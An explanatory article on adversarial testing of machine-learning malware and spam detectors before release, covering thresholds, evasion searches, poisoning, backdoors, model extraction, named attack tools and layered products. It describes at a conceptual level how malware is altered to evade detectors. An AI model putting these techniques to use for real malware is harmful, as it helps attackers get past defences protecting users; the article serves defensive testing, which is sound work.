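# Testing machine-learning security products for adversarial weaknesses before release

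## Security models, their weaknesses and the attackers a test assumes

Antivirus programs, email filters and network monitors increasingly use machine learning to decide what is malicious. The learned part of such a product, called a security model or analytic, scores files, messages or events for signs of malicious activity, using rules that a training program derived from past examples. Criminals have good reason to study those rules and work around them, or to tamper with the examples. In adversarial testing, the developer, or someone the developer appoints, attacks the model before the product ships and records which attacks succeed and the resources they required.

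The research behind this practice goes back about twenty years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on learned spam filters to 2004. The first known tampering with a security tool's training data came in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

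### From file to verdict

Windows malware detectors are a much-studied example. A static detector reads the file on disk without running it and converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark of 3.2 million files and the software that does this conversion. For a Windows program, the list has 2,568 entries. Some are simple facts, such as the file's size or the number of certificates in its digital signature. Others record how often each byte value occurs, the header information Windows uses to load the program, and whether the file contains any of 76 text patterns that may indicate its purpose.

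The model learns during training how to combine those numbers into a single score. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on the features of 2.6 million files, each labeled malicious or harmless. LightGBM builds decision trees in sequence, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and they stopped it after 500 rounds. To score a new file, the model runs the file's features through every tree and adds up the outputs.

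The labels matter as much as the trees. Joyce and colleagues took them from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They dropped all other files. The model therefore learns to reproduce a consensus of existing products, and the benchmark leaves out the doubtful cases on which a customer might most want a second opinion.

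A second design uses a neural network that learns patterns from the raw bytes instead of relying on hand-made features. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces this work from MalConv, an early detector that later designs followed, to recent transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The version of MalConv that Ponte, Gibert and colleagues tested in *EXE-Bench* (2026) reads up to two million bytes and replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. It then slides filters along the sequence and keeps only each filter's strongest response. The last layer computes the score from these responses.

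Ponte and colleagues trained 30 research models on the same files and ranked them by a combined score for accuracy, how well they aged, resistance to attack and speed. A tree model with hand-made features came first with 0.86 out of 1, just ahead of a raw-byte network with 0.85. Accuracy on ordinary files is evidently a poor guide to behaviour under attack. MalConv matched the winner's accuracy of 0.99 on files from the same period as the training data, but scored only 0.18 for resistance to attack, compared with the winner's 0.80.

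### The threshold and the price of false alarms

The product compares the score with a detection threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the product treats the input as malicious and blocks the file or raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the model wrongly flags.

In practice, developers set the threshold by the false-positive rate, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. A product that scans a million harmless files a day raises 1,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1%, and 10,000 at 1%. Each one may stop a payroll program from working or take up ten minutes of an analyst's time. The developer decides what false-positive rate customers will tolerate, scores a large set of harmless files, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them scores above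 it. This threshold then determines the detection rate. The harmless set has to be large because 0.1% of 10,000 files is only ten files, so a handful of unusual installers would shift the estimate.

Joyce and colleagues' model detects 94.48% of the malware in its test set at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a customer had a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, the model would catch about 945 of the malicious files and raise 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in twelve would be real. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

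The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the volume of files and on who reads the alerts. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that ran at two settings. At a rate of 0.1%, it gave the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, 2.18 false alerts and 2.48 true ones a day. A company that only wanted to check the packages it used could tolerate a threshold tuned to 10%, which produced 1.24 false alerts a day. A false-positive rate measured on one population of files does not carry over to another. The company's stream contained no attacks, and the detector classified 97.12% of it correctly, so the actual rate there was just under 3%.

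To evade detection, an attacker must get a malicious file's score below the threshold. A file that starts well above it may need heavy changes, while one that starts just above it might need only a single small change. A test therefore measures the released product's robustness only if it uses the threshold that ships. Ponte and colleagues set every model that allowed it to a 1% false-positive rate before attacking any, which stops a model from looking robust merely because it flags nearly everything.

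### Coding bugs and learned weaknesses

Software makers already have a routine for finding security flaws before release. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), written by Microsoft employees, attributes this to an error in a single line of code that ran by default and let an attacker overflow a memory buffer. In January 2002 Microsoft halted new development for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix the known security bugs. The practices from those months became the secure development lifecycle (SDL), which assigns security work to each stage of making software, from requirements to response after release. The paper reports that, after the SDL was introduced, Windows Vista had 45% fewer vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server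 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000, though these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the SDL from that of other changes between versions.

A weakness that a model learns in training may have no faulty line of code to correct. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that because these models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, their flaws are often harder to pin down than those of ordinary software, yet can be easy to exploit. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) recounts an attack on a PDF malware detector which revealed that the presence of font objects weighed heavily in its verdicts. Fonts are harmless, but they happened to separate malicious from benign files in the training data, so the model learned to rely on them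 even though the code worked as intended.

Retraining a model does not guarantee that a weakness stays fixed. A corrected line of code stays corrected until someone edits it, but training from scratch recomputes all of the model's parameters. The old weakness can return if the new files still contain the misleading pattern, and a different mix of files can create a new one. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. CSET also expected fixes for such flaws to be partial and to reduce performance. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed resistance to evasion without a loss of accuracy as an open problem.

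Ordinary accuracy tests also fail to reveal these weaknesses. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, but that enough products later flagged for the files to count as malicious. They measured their model with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 when a model finds most malware while flagging few harmless files. The model scored 0.9971 on the normal test set and 0.5722 on the missed files mixed with the same harmless ones. Part of that drop occurs because malware is much rarer in the second mix, which lowers the score. But malware was even rarer in another test, which used 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data, and the model still scored 0.8992, so most of the drop must occur because the missed files are harder to detect.

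### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model extraction

NIST's taxonomy provides standard names for the attacks. In November 2026, NIST still listed the March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, as final, with no successor. The taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment, and by whether they damage the system's availability, the integrity of its verdicts, or the privacy of its data and design.

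Evasion attacks target a deployed model without changing it. The attacker alters a malicious input so that the model classifies it as harmless, while keeping its harmful effect.

Poisoning comes earlier, and means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. A crude attack can make the whole model useless. In one early experiment, researchers fed a spam filter spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, until it flagged legitimate mail too and was no longer usable. Poisoning can also target a few chosen files and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which makes it much harder to notice. The attacker often doesn't need to break in, because security companies collect files from public sharing services and label them by antivirus verdict, so anyone who submits files has some influence on the training set. Vassilev and colleagues cite a recorded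 incident in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a sharing platform to get that family misclassified.

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in training, that makes the model err when a chosen pattern appears. Attackers usually plant it through a special form of poisoning. They put the pattern into some training files, and the model learns to associate it with the harmless class. Later they add the same pattern to real malware. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training data and the later input, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other class of attack. Files without the pattern get normal verdicts, so a test set that lacks the pattern won't reveal the backdoor.

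In model extraction, an attacker submits many inputs to a model, collects the outputs and uses them to build a copy that performs about as well. NIST classifies this as a privacy attack, although the secret at stake is the vendor's own design. Extraction is often a step toward evasion, since the attacker can then study the copy at leisure. Researchers trained a copy of the email protection system sold by the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

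### What a test has to fix in advance

"The detector resists attack" means nothing until someone specifies the attack. Take a malicious file *z*. Let φ(*z*) be its features, *s* the model's score and *t* the detection threshold, and suppose the model detects the file at first, so that *s*(φ(*z*)) ≥ *t*. An evasion test looks for a change *T* with

*s*(φ(*T*(*z*))) < *t*,

where *T* comes from a permitted set of changes and *T*(*z*) still does what *z* did. This simplifies a definition by Pierazzi and colleagues. A tester has to settle the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the permitted changes before any result can mean much.

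The formula describes the most common goal, which is to get a given malicious file to score below the threshold. A stricter goal is a score well below the threshold, so that the file still evades detection after a small model update or a slight lowering of the threshold. Other attackers try to get harmless files flagged, either to discredit a product or to make its users switch it off. A test that counts only missed malware will not detect these attacks.

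Tests assume different levels of attacker knowledge. In white-box testing, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including any built-in defences. In black-box testing, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be scores or only verdicts; verdicts alone give the attacker less information. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows which features the model uses but not its parameters. An attacker without full access can also use a transfer attack, building it on a substitute model and then using it against the real one. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) point out in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* that this works only if the substitute approximates the target well, and that a good substitute is neither always available nor easy to build.

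Black-box attacks look more realistic, but a developer has good reason to run white-box tests too. They are easy to run because the developer owns the model, and they come closer to the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge in their own experiments because, as in cryptography, a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of it. Black-box tests are useful for estimating how many attempts an outsider would need. If the model is made of decision trees, even a tester with full access may have to search by trial and error, because such a model has no smooth gradient to follow.

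The permitted changes are the hardest of the three to write down. Pierazzi and colleagues break them into four parts:

- which alterations the attacker can make at all, for instance adding content but not removing any;
- what the altered object must still do;
- whether it would look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which clean-up steps it must survive, such as a tool that strips unused code before the model sees the file.

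An attack that ignores the product's clean-up steps can look highly effective in the laboratory but fail against the full product, while testing too few kinds of alteration makes a weak model look strong.

The size of the attacker's change to the file also matters, because a single success rate would not distinguish a model that fails after a few changed bytes from one that fails only when the file has doubled in size. Ponte and colleagues count the bytes an attacker has to insert, delete or replace, and plot the model's detection rate on the modified malware against that number. Their attacks range from editing a small region to injecting megabytes.

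### A changed file must still work

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where the rules are simpler. Demetrio and colleagues show the textbook case, a photograph of a school bus that a model recognises with 94% confidence. After a slight change to the pixels, the model classifies it as an ostrich with 97% confidence. The attacker chooses a change *δ* to the picture *x* that maximises the model's error on *x* + *δ*, keeping the size of *δ* below a small limit ε so that a person would still see a bus. Any pixel can take any value in its range and the result is still a picture.

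A program is much easier to break. Demetrio and colleagues note that one misplaced byte can ruin the whole file. Limiting the size of a change also stops being meaningful, because nobody looks at a program's bytes, and adding content that never runs may take the attacker almost no effort. Instead, the changes must preserve function. Malware must still do its harm, a fraudulent email must still get its message across to the reader, and network traffic must still obey the rules of its protocol.

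A file that no longer runs does not count as a successful evasion, because it harms nobody and the model that lets it through has arguably made no mistake. A tester who counts it reports a weakness that no attacker could use, and the developer may spend weeks fixing it.

Because the model receives only a file's features, testers can easily mistake a change in those features for a working attack. They can readily compute which of the 2,568 feature values an attacker would want to change, but it is often impossible to build a program with exactly the resulting values. Adding one element to a program tends to bring in others that it depends on, and these change further features in ways the attacker did not choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these further features side-effect features. They also proved that a working evasive file can exist only if an evasive change exists among the feature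 vectors under the corresponding constraints. If no allowed change to the feature values evades the model, then no real file can evade it by those means. The reverse does not hold, so testers who find an evasive feature vector still have to try building a real file from it. A search that fails to find an evasive vector does not show whether one exists.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a changed program does the same as the original, so testers have to run both and compare them. Many have done this poorly. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined published attacks on Android malware detectors, most of which had been checked for little more than whether the altered app could be installed or started. Of 50 apps released with one such attack, all installed, but only 20 ran without crashing, and only 8 still behaved like their originals when the researchers compared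 their calls to the operating system. For the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had published with their theory, none of the apps produced by the original code worked when launched. After two repairs all of them ran, but a good share still behaved differently from the originals.

Allowing for apps that an attack breaks can greatly reduce its reported success rate, which is the share of malicious inputs the model first detected that the attack then gets past it. For one earlier attack on one detector, Scano and colleagues measured a success rate of 84%, which fell to an estimated 48% after this correction. Their own method went from 94% to 86%. The correction is rough because they multiplied the success rate by the share of working apps in a sample, which assumes that apps that evade the detector break as often as apps that do not. Even so, the results give less reason to take comfort in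 the failures of earlier attacks. CSET had described attacks on learned models as brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats. That was fair for many of the older attacks on Android detectors, but it does not fit Scano and colleagues' method, which kept 46 of 50 apps working.

Function tests can also be too strict. Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, so a single comparison may show a difference that the attacker's change did not cause. *Tarallo* (2025) describes running each original and each altered sample five times in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing malware, to tell chance variation from real damage. The tools used to alter samples can also cause failures. Two of the apps that Scano and colleagues counted as broken also failed when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changing anything, so it helps to run an unaltered copy of each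 sample through the same tools.

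## Searching for malicious inputs that the model misses

Once the tester has settled the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, the search for evasive versions of known malware can begin.

### The steps of an evasion test

The tester first runs a collection of malware through the model at the threshold that will ship, and keeps the files it detects. Files the model already misses are also a problem, but counting them as evasions inflates the attack's success because they needed no attack. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered tens of thousands of Windows malware files and scored them with the model released alongside EMBER, the 2018 predecessor of EMBER2024. That model missed 57.9% of one collection before they altered it. They therefore calculated the attack success rate from the 18,750 files it did detect. Once altered,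 18,441 of those files (98.35%) evaded detection.

A test that compares several models should attack each with the same files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared nine versions of one detector and attacked only the malware that all nine detected. Otherwise, a version that barely detected some difficult files would be tested on them, while a version that missed them would not. This method reduces the sample size. In one month, at the strictest setting, only 54 files qualified, so each file changed the result by almost two percentage points.

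Next, the tester lists the permitted changes and sets a budget, such as a maximum number of added bytes or model queries. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate the list of changes from the method that chooses among them, because a longer list can make an attack's search method look better than it is. When they compared search methods on Android detectors, they gave every method the same list of code fragments from harmless apps and the same budget of 20 queries per file.

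After running the search, the tester confirms that each evasive file still works. Running every candidate in a sandbox takes a long time, so most tools make only changes designed to preserve function, and the tester checks only the finished files. Košťál and Jureček skipped this check, although they note that the tools sometimes produce faulty programs, so the share of working evasions may be lower than 98.35%.

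Finally, testers record how many files evaded the model at each budget, how many queries this took, and how much the files grew. It also helps to reduce each successful change to the parts needed for evasion. The tool MAB-Malware does this by removing alterations from an evasive file as long as it still evades the model. The few that remain show the developer what the model reacts to, which is more useful for fixing it than the success rate.

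### What the search can and cannot find

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for a file *x*, with feature extraction included. Let *c*(*T*) be the cost of a change *T*, and *B* the budget. The search tries to

minimise *f*(*T*(*x*)) over all allowed changes *T* with *c*(*T*) ≤ *B*,

and the tester counts an evasion if the result falls below the threshold *t* and the altered file still works.

If *m*(*x*) is the true minimum score, the robust detection rate is the share of malicious files for which *m*(*x*) ≥ *t*, meaning that the model still detects them after an attacker makes the best allowed changes. Nobody can compute *m*(*x*) by trying every combination of allowed changes. For example, McFadden and colleagues' list for one set of features has 3,143 code fragments, which gives more than 10²⁸ ways to choose ten. A practical search covers a tiny part of this space and returns the lowest score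 it finds, which is at least *m*(*x*).

A successful attack proves that the model can miss a changed version of that file, but a failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. Suppose a model detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and a search gets 180 of the 900 past it. The attack success rate is 20%, and the model still detects 720 files, so its robust detection rate is at most 72%. If a second attack gets another 90 files through, the limit drops to 63%. More searching can only lower this limit. Establishing a minimum requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof covering every change of a stated kind.

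The upper limit depends on checking whether the files still work. If half of those first 180 files no longer run, the attack produced only 90 real evasions, and the limit is 81%.

### Following the gradient

Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next change. With white-box access to a neural network, the tester can calculate the gradient, which gives, for every input number, how much the score would move if that number changed slightly. The search alters the inputs that matter most, recalculates and repeats. A standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

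*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₖ))).

Here *J* measures the model's error, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back within the allowed distance of the original whenever it falls outside.

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a gradient attack on a Windows malware detector belonging to the researchers' employer, McAfee. The detector was a neural network with 491 features, each recording how often a program made a particular request to the operating system. The researchers only added requests, so that the malware would keep its original behaviour. After they changed 12 features, the detection rate on 28,874 malicious files fell to 9.9%. Adding features at random did not lower the rate, so the drop depended on using the gradient to choose them. The reported count of 26,015 evasions is somewhat high because it includes files that the model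 would have missed anyway; in a related test, it missed about 12% of unaltered malware.

A year later, McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020) reported a similar test on Android. The company trained a four-layer network on about 120,000 harmless and 5,500 malicious apps from DREBIN, a public dataset, using about 1,500 features. Changing fewer than ten features allowed nearly all the malware to evade detection. Adding two requests to one malicious app changed the network's output from 91% confidence that the app was malicious to 100% confidence that it was harmless.

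Both tests mostly altered lists of numbers instead of working programs, except for a single Windows program in the 2019 work. A researcher edited its source code to make one extra request eight times, and the detector's confidence fell from 98.43% to zero. In 2026 McFadden and colleagues found the same weakness from a much harder position. They attacked DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same kind of Android features, with whole code fragments and without access to its gradient. They succeeded on 96.5% of the files when they could practise on a similar model first.

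Gradients suit images better than programs, because a program's bytes and features can't take in-between values. Demetrio and colleagues describe a workaround for networks that read raw bytes, in which the search calculates which direction would lower the network's score and then picks the real byte closest to it. Adding up to 4 kilobytes of content this way noticeably reduced the detection rates of several networks within 5 to 20 rounds.

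### Learning from the model's answers

Query-based search doesn't need a gradient, so it also works on decision trees and on products whose internals the tester can't inspect. A genetic algorithm scores a group of altered files, combines the most successful alterations into a new group, and repeats. Demetrio and colleagues started theirs with content taken from harmless programs, and it needed between 10 and 500 queries to evade a tree model. They report that earlier black-box attacks typically needed tens of thousands. The files grew by 700 kilobytes on average.

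Reinforcement learning instead trains a program, called an agent, over many files. The agent changes a file, is told whether the model flags it, and earns a reward when a file gets through, so it gradually learns which sequences of changes tend to work. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* against a tree model trained on 100,000 Windows files. The agent could make up to 20 changes to each file and was told only whether the model flagged the result. It succeeded on 16% of 200 new files, compared with 13% for random changes. That 3-point difference is about six files, and the sampling error on 200 files is about 2.6 percentage points, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the learning helped. They also uploaded 20 altered files to VirusTotal, where the median number of products that flagged them fell from 31 of 63 to 18.

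The method has since improved a great deal. At each step, McFadden and colleagues' agent either adds another code fragment or submits the app to the detector. It receives a small penalty for each step, so it learns to use fewer changes and queries. They trained it on substitute models and then attacked seven kinds of Android detector, with three sets of features and two training years, for a total of 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. Across all pairings, the agent got 78.8% of the malware past the detector within 20 queries, seeing only the detector's verdicts. Choosing fragments at random from the same list got 59.4% through.

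Even choosing fragments at random, an attacker with a good stock of harmless code would have got past these detectors more often than not. Both figures may be too high, though, because McFadden and colleagues calculated how each fragment changes an app's features and assumed that it leaves the app's behaviour intact. Scano and colleagues found that many apps built by an earlier attack of this type did not work properly.

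### Attacking through a substitute

Huang and colleagues also tried a transfer attack on the McAfee detector. With a substitute trained on the same 491 features, altering two features cut the real detector's detection rate to 14.7%. When the substitute recorded only whether a program made a request, and not how often, the real detector still caught 69.5% of the altered malware. How a product prepares its features can therefore matter as much to an attacker as the model itself. In its 2020 Android test, McAfee reported that a transfer attack cut detection from 92% to nearly zero, but it did not describe the substitute, so it is hard to tell how much information the attack started with.

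Malware altered to evade one model can also evade commercial products. Demetrio and colleagues altered a sample of the Petya ransomware until it evaded their own tree model, then uploaded it to VirusTotal, where the number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that got malware past Gmail's scanner using one of the scanner's openly available components.

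A search that works well on one model can transfer badly to others. Košťál and Jureček cite results in which AMG, a reinforcement-learning tool, evaded the EMBER model 53.84% of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time. When AMG chose its changes at random, it evaded those products 11.65% of the time. The trained agent had apparently learned the peculiarities of EMBER. McFadden and colleagues tried to avoid this by transferring the trained agent instead of the finished files, which raised the success rate by a relative 82%. The agent still queries the target, so their method combines transfer with query-based search.

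In a transfer test, developers craft malicious inputs that evade a substitute model, then try them on the product. This estimates what an outsider could achieve without attracting attention by sending the product thousands of queries. A low success rate may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy of the product's model.

### Tools and their condition

Several research groups have released tools that automate these searches for Windows malware. The most recent public evidence on the tools' condition comes from Košťál and Jureček, who deployed five of them on a server for their May 2026 dataset.

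| Tool | Search method | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | Reinforcement learning; Anderson and colleagues' 2017 code | Left out, because MAB-Malware covers much the same ground |
| MAB-Malware | Reinforcement learning, then removal of unneeded changes | Ran as supplied, from a ready-made container |
| SecML Malware | Library of gradient-guided and genetic attacks | Needed updated dependencies and a custom script |
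| AMG | Reinforcement learning, with a random mode | Needed updated dependencies; some output files exceeded 1 gigabyte |
| Pesidious | Reinforcement learning plus generated content | Needed updated dependencies; some outputs were duplicates or unaltered |
| MalwareTotal | Reinforcement learning with the widest range of changes | Code available only on request; needed bug fixes, a new packing tool and retraining |

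None of these is a maintained product. Košťál and Jureček describe them all as research projects with outdated dependencies, bugs and processes that froze, and they had to write software to restart or abandon stuck runs. A team that wants to use one before every release should expect to maintain its own copy. For gradient attacks on feature lists, McAfee's researchers used CleverHans, a general library that doesn't account for file formats, so they had to make sure themselves that the changes were possible in a real program.

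A faulty tool can distort the result without stopping the run. Pesidious produced the same output for several different inputs 332 times in one collection and 2,143 times in the other, and it returned hundreds of files unchanged. Košťál and Jureček noticed this only in their final validation. Testers can catch both faults in seconds by comparing the hash, or digital fingerprint, of every output with those of the inputs and the other outputs.

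They kept at most one altered version of each file, usually the one with the lowest EMBER score. In their second collection, 92.20% of the detected malware then evaded EMBER, a slightly lower share than in the first. The tools did far worse against newer detectors, with relatively little success against EMBER2024's model. Most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted well, though some others on VirusTotal did not.

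The altered files' low success against the newer model partly reflects how poorly they transferred to it. Three of the six set-ups used EMBER as their target and only one used EMBER2024, so most of the files had never been adapted to the newer model. The newer model may well be more robust than the old one, but these results are not enough to conclude that it is robust.

### Why failed attacks reassure too easily

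A weak search for evasive inputs can lead to a strong claim about a model's robustness. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues made up to ten random changes, all meant to preserve function, to each of 1,000 malicious files. They scanned the results with four commercial antivirus products and two learned models: MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and a model that looks for short byte sequences. Between 130 and 783 files evaded each antivirus product, while 20 evaded MalConv and three evaded the other model. They concluded that the learned models appeared "truly immune" to this technique.

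The thresholds favored the learned models in this comparison. These models wrongly flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files, while one of the antivirus products flagged 0.6%. With such a low threshold, a malicious file's score must drop a long way before the file passes, but few customers would accept a product that blocks one harmless program in eleven. In another experiment in the same paper, Fleshman and colleagues hid malicious code in 13,560 harmless programs. MalConv flagged only 18.8% of them, and it had already flagged almost all of those before the infection.

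Later attacks on MalConv used a directed search. MalGuise reroutes calls inside a program, using the detector's score to decide which ones. Li and colleagues ran it against a version of MalConv set to a false-positive rate of 1%, and more than 90% of the malware evaded detection. The 2018 result was correct for random changes at that threshold, but it did not extend to attackers who choose their changes.

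Even two directed attacks can have very different success rates against the same model. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, the strongest earlier attack evaded an Android detector called DRMD 25.2% of the time, while their own attack evaded it 90.2% of the time. Both attacks used the same list of changes and the same number of queries. Košťál and Jureček cite a similar case in which Demetrio and colleagues' genetic attack had success rates of 17.33% and 14.93% against two unnamed commercial products, while MalwareTotal reached 92.63% and 98.52%. A vendor who had run only the genetic attack would have reported that the product stopped about five out of six altered files.

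### Masked gradients and badly fitted attacks

Some attacks fail because of errors in their own calculations. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes gradient masking, in which a white-box attack estimates the gradient wrongly and the model seems more robust than it is. The paper studies networks that read marks on voting ballots. After training, these networks were often so confident that rounding in the computer's arithmetic made the gradient exactly zero. The attack then had no direction to follow, even if a very small change would have fooled the network. Using a different formula for the model's error gave the attack a usable gradient again.

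Three checks can expose gradient masking. The simplest is to print the gradients and look for zeros. The second is to raise the budget step by step. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the success rate of a sound search should not fall as the budget grows. In the ballot study, it sometimes fell. The third is to compare the result with attacks that use no gradient. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) made this comparison for a malware defence. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time, and attacks without gradients 18.7% to 31.5%. If the gradient had been misleading, the attacks that ignored it should have done better. This is fair evidence against masking, but both groups of attacks could still be weak.

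An attack can also fail because nobody adapted it to the data. Many Android detectors use features that are either 0 or 1, but a gradient attack produces values such as 0.7, which the tester has to round. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested different ways of rounding in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. One well-known attack on an undefended network succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of two common rounding methods, and 100% of the time with a method they designed.

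Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested PAD-SMA, an Android defence. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient attacks had each succeeded against it less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on how many features they could change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built an attack for features that can only be 0 or 1, which succeeded 94.56% of the time, and 36.34% when it could change fewer than ten features. The new attack explains only part of the increase, because a version of the older PGD method also reached 79.90% in their tests. They attribute the lower rates in earlier evaluations to running attacks for too few rounds and using the same settings against every defence. Since they altered only feature values, their results don't show how many working apps would evade PAD-SMA, but the earlier 16.55% figure is no longer a reason to trust it.

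Some products add a second model that looks for signs of tampering. An attack that ignores it will fail even if a slightly better-informed attacker would succeed. In an adaptive attack, the tester includes every defence in the search. If *g* is the second model's suspicion score, the search minimises

*f*(*T*(*x*)) + λ · *g*(*T*(*x*)),

where the tester adjusts the weight λ until the altered file satisfies both models. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked four defences of this kind adaptively. More than 90% of the malware got past each of them with fewer than ten changed features, and all of it with 20.

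A model's design can similarly hide a weakness. Ponte and colleagues point out that some networks read only a short stretch of each file, so they never process content that an attack adds after it. Such a model gets a good robustness score without having resisted the attack. The tester should check how much of each change the model receives, and repeat the attack with changes that fall inside the part it reads.

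Any test should include two controls that take little effort. The first makes random changes to the inputs, which shows whether the search contributes anything. The second runs the attack against a model with a known weakness. Li and colleagues' attack on MalConv served this purpose, since it reproduced the success rate that MalGuise's developers had reported. If an attack fails on a model that it is known to beat, its failure on the new product is not evidence that the product is robust.

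### Resistance that does not carry over

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested AdvDA, a detector that adapts to drift, the gradual change in malware that makes a trained model go out of date. AdvDA converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with an image-recognition network. Every month it retrains on older files and 500 recent ones. They tested it over five monthly updates in 2024, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

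Li and colleagues attacked the detector with two methods, PGD and MalGuise. PGD had full access to the model and could make small changes anywhere in the image. MalGuise edited the program itself, used only the model's score, and could enlarge the file by at most 5%. They tested the undefended detector and eight versions they had retrained on evasive samples, six with PGD and two with MalGuise. The table gives average attack success rates for four of the nine versions.

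| Version of the detector | PGD, larger changes | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% |
| Trained on small PGD changes | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained on larger PGD changes | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Trained on MalGuise's versions of recent malware | 100% | 5.1% |

Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other. The drop from 12.9% to 10.2% in the last column is smaller than the month-to-month variation. Training also did not reliably protect against a stronger form of the same attack. The version trained on small PGD changes let through 3.2% of the malware when the attack was limited to changes of that size, but 75.9% when it could make changes four times as large.

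The two columns also measure different things. Li and colleagues applied PGD to the images without building programs from the results, so the 100% figure doesn't show that all real malware can evade the detector. But the model itself provides no safety margin, so any protection has to come from the difficulty of producing a program with the right image. MalGuise works on real program files, so its 12.9% figure is more realistic, but it is also less certain. Li and colleagues think that the image network is insensitive to small local edits, which leaves the search with little feedback. Their control run on MalConv shows that the attack was working, but a search designed around this detector might have found more.

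## Testing the model inside the whole product

Customers rarely use a security model on its own. In a product it works alongside signatures, which are patterns that experts have extracted from known malware, and often alongside other models. If every layer examines every file and any of them can block it, then for an altered malicious file

P(product misses it) = P(model misses it) × P(all other layers miss it, given that the model does).

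A test of the model alone measures only the first factor on the right. If the other layers catch most of what the model misses, the product is safer than the model's score suggests. It can also be less safe, because many products use one component to decide which scanner sees a file, and an attacker who fools that component may bypass the strong model.

### What the other layers catch

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that inserts extra functions into Windows malware until a detector no longer flags it. Between 85% and 100% of the malware got past three research models. When the attack's developers ran 5,029 altered files through three commercial antivirus products, only 14% to 18% got through, and the products may have missed some of those even without the changes. ClamAV, which relies only on signatures, missed 74%. *PhantomCall* attributes the commercial products' resistance to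 features the attack doesn't change, such as the text in a file and the Windows functions it calls. But the developers had not adapted the files to those products. A tool that adapts its files to the target can evade detection far more often, as MalwareTotal did in the results that Košťál and Jureček cite.

To measure how much each layer contributes, a tester needs a product whose layers can be removed. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) built one from public components in *SLIFER*. It checks a file against signatures, then scores it with MalConv and a tree model, and finally runs it in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows, so that another model can judge its behaviour. It stops at the first alarm. The researchers altered 1,000 malicious files and got 388 of them past the tree model. The whole pipeline caught 86% of those 388, so about 54 of the 1,000 got through. Without the emulator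 stage it caught 76%, and without the signatures 71%.

The signatures helped largely by accident. The attack pads malware with content from harmless programs, and some padded files matched signatures that the originals had not. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* that more padding sometimes made malware easier to detect, because one of the harmless programs contained text that set off a rule. An attacker who knows the rules can borrow from a different program. Padding also helped a few files evade signatures in the SLIFER tests, since some signatures don't apply to files above a certain size.

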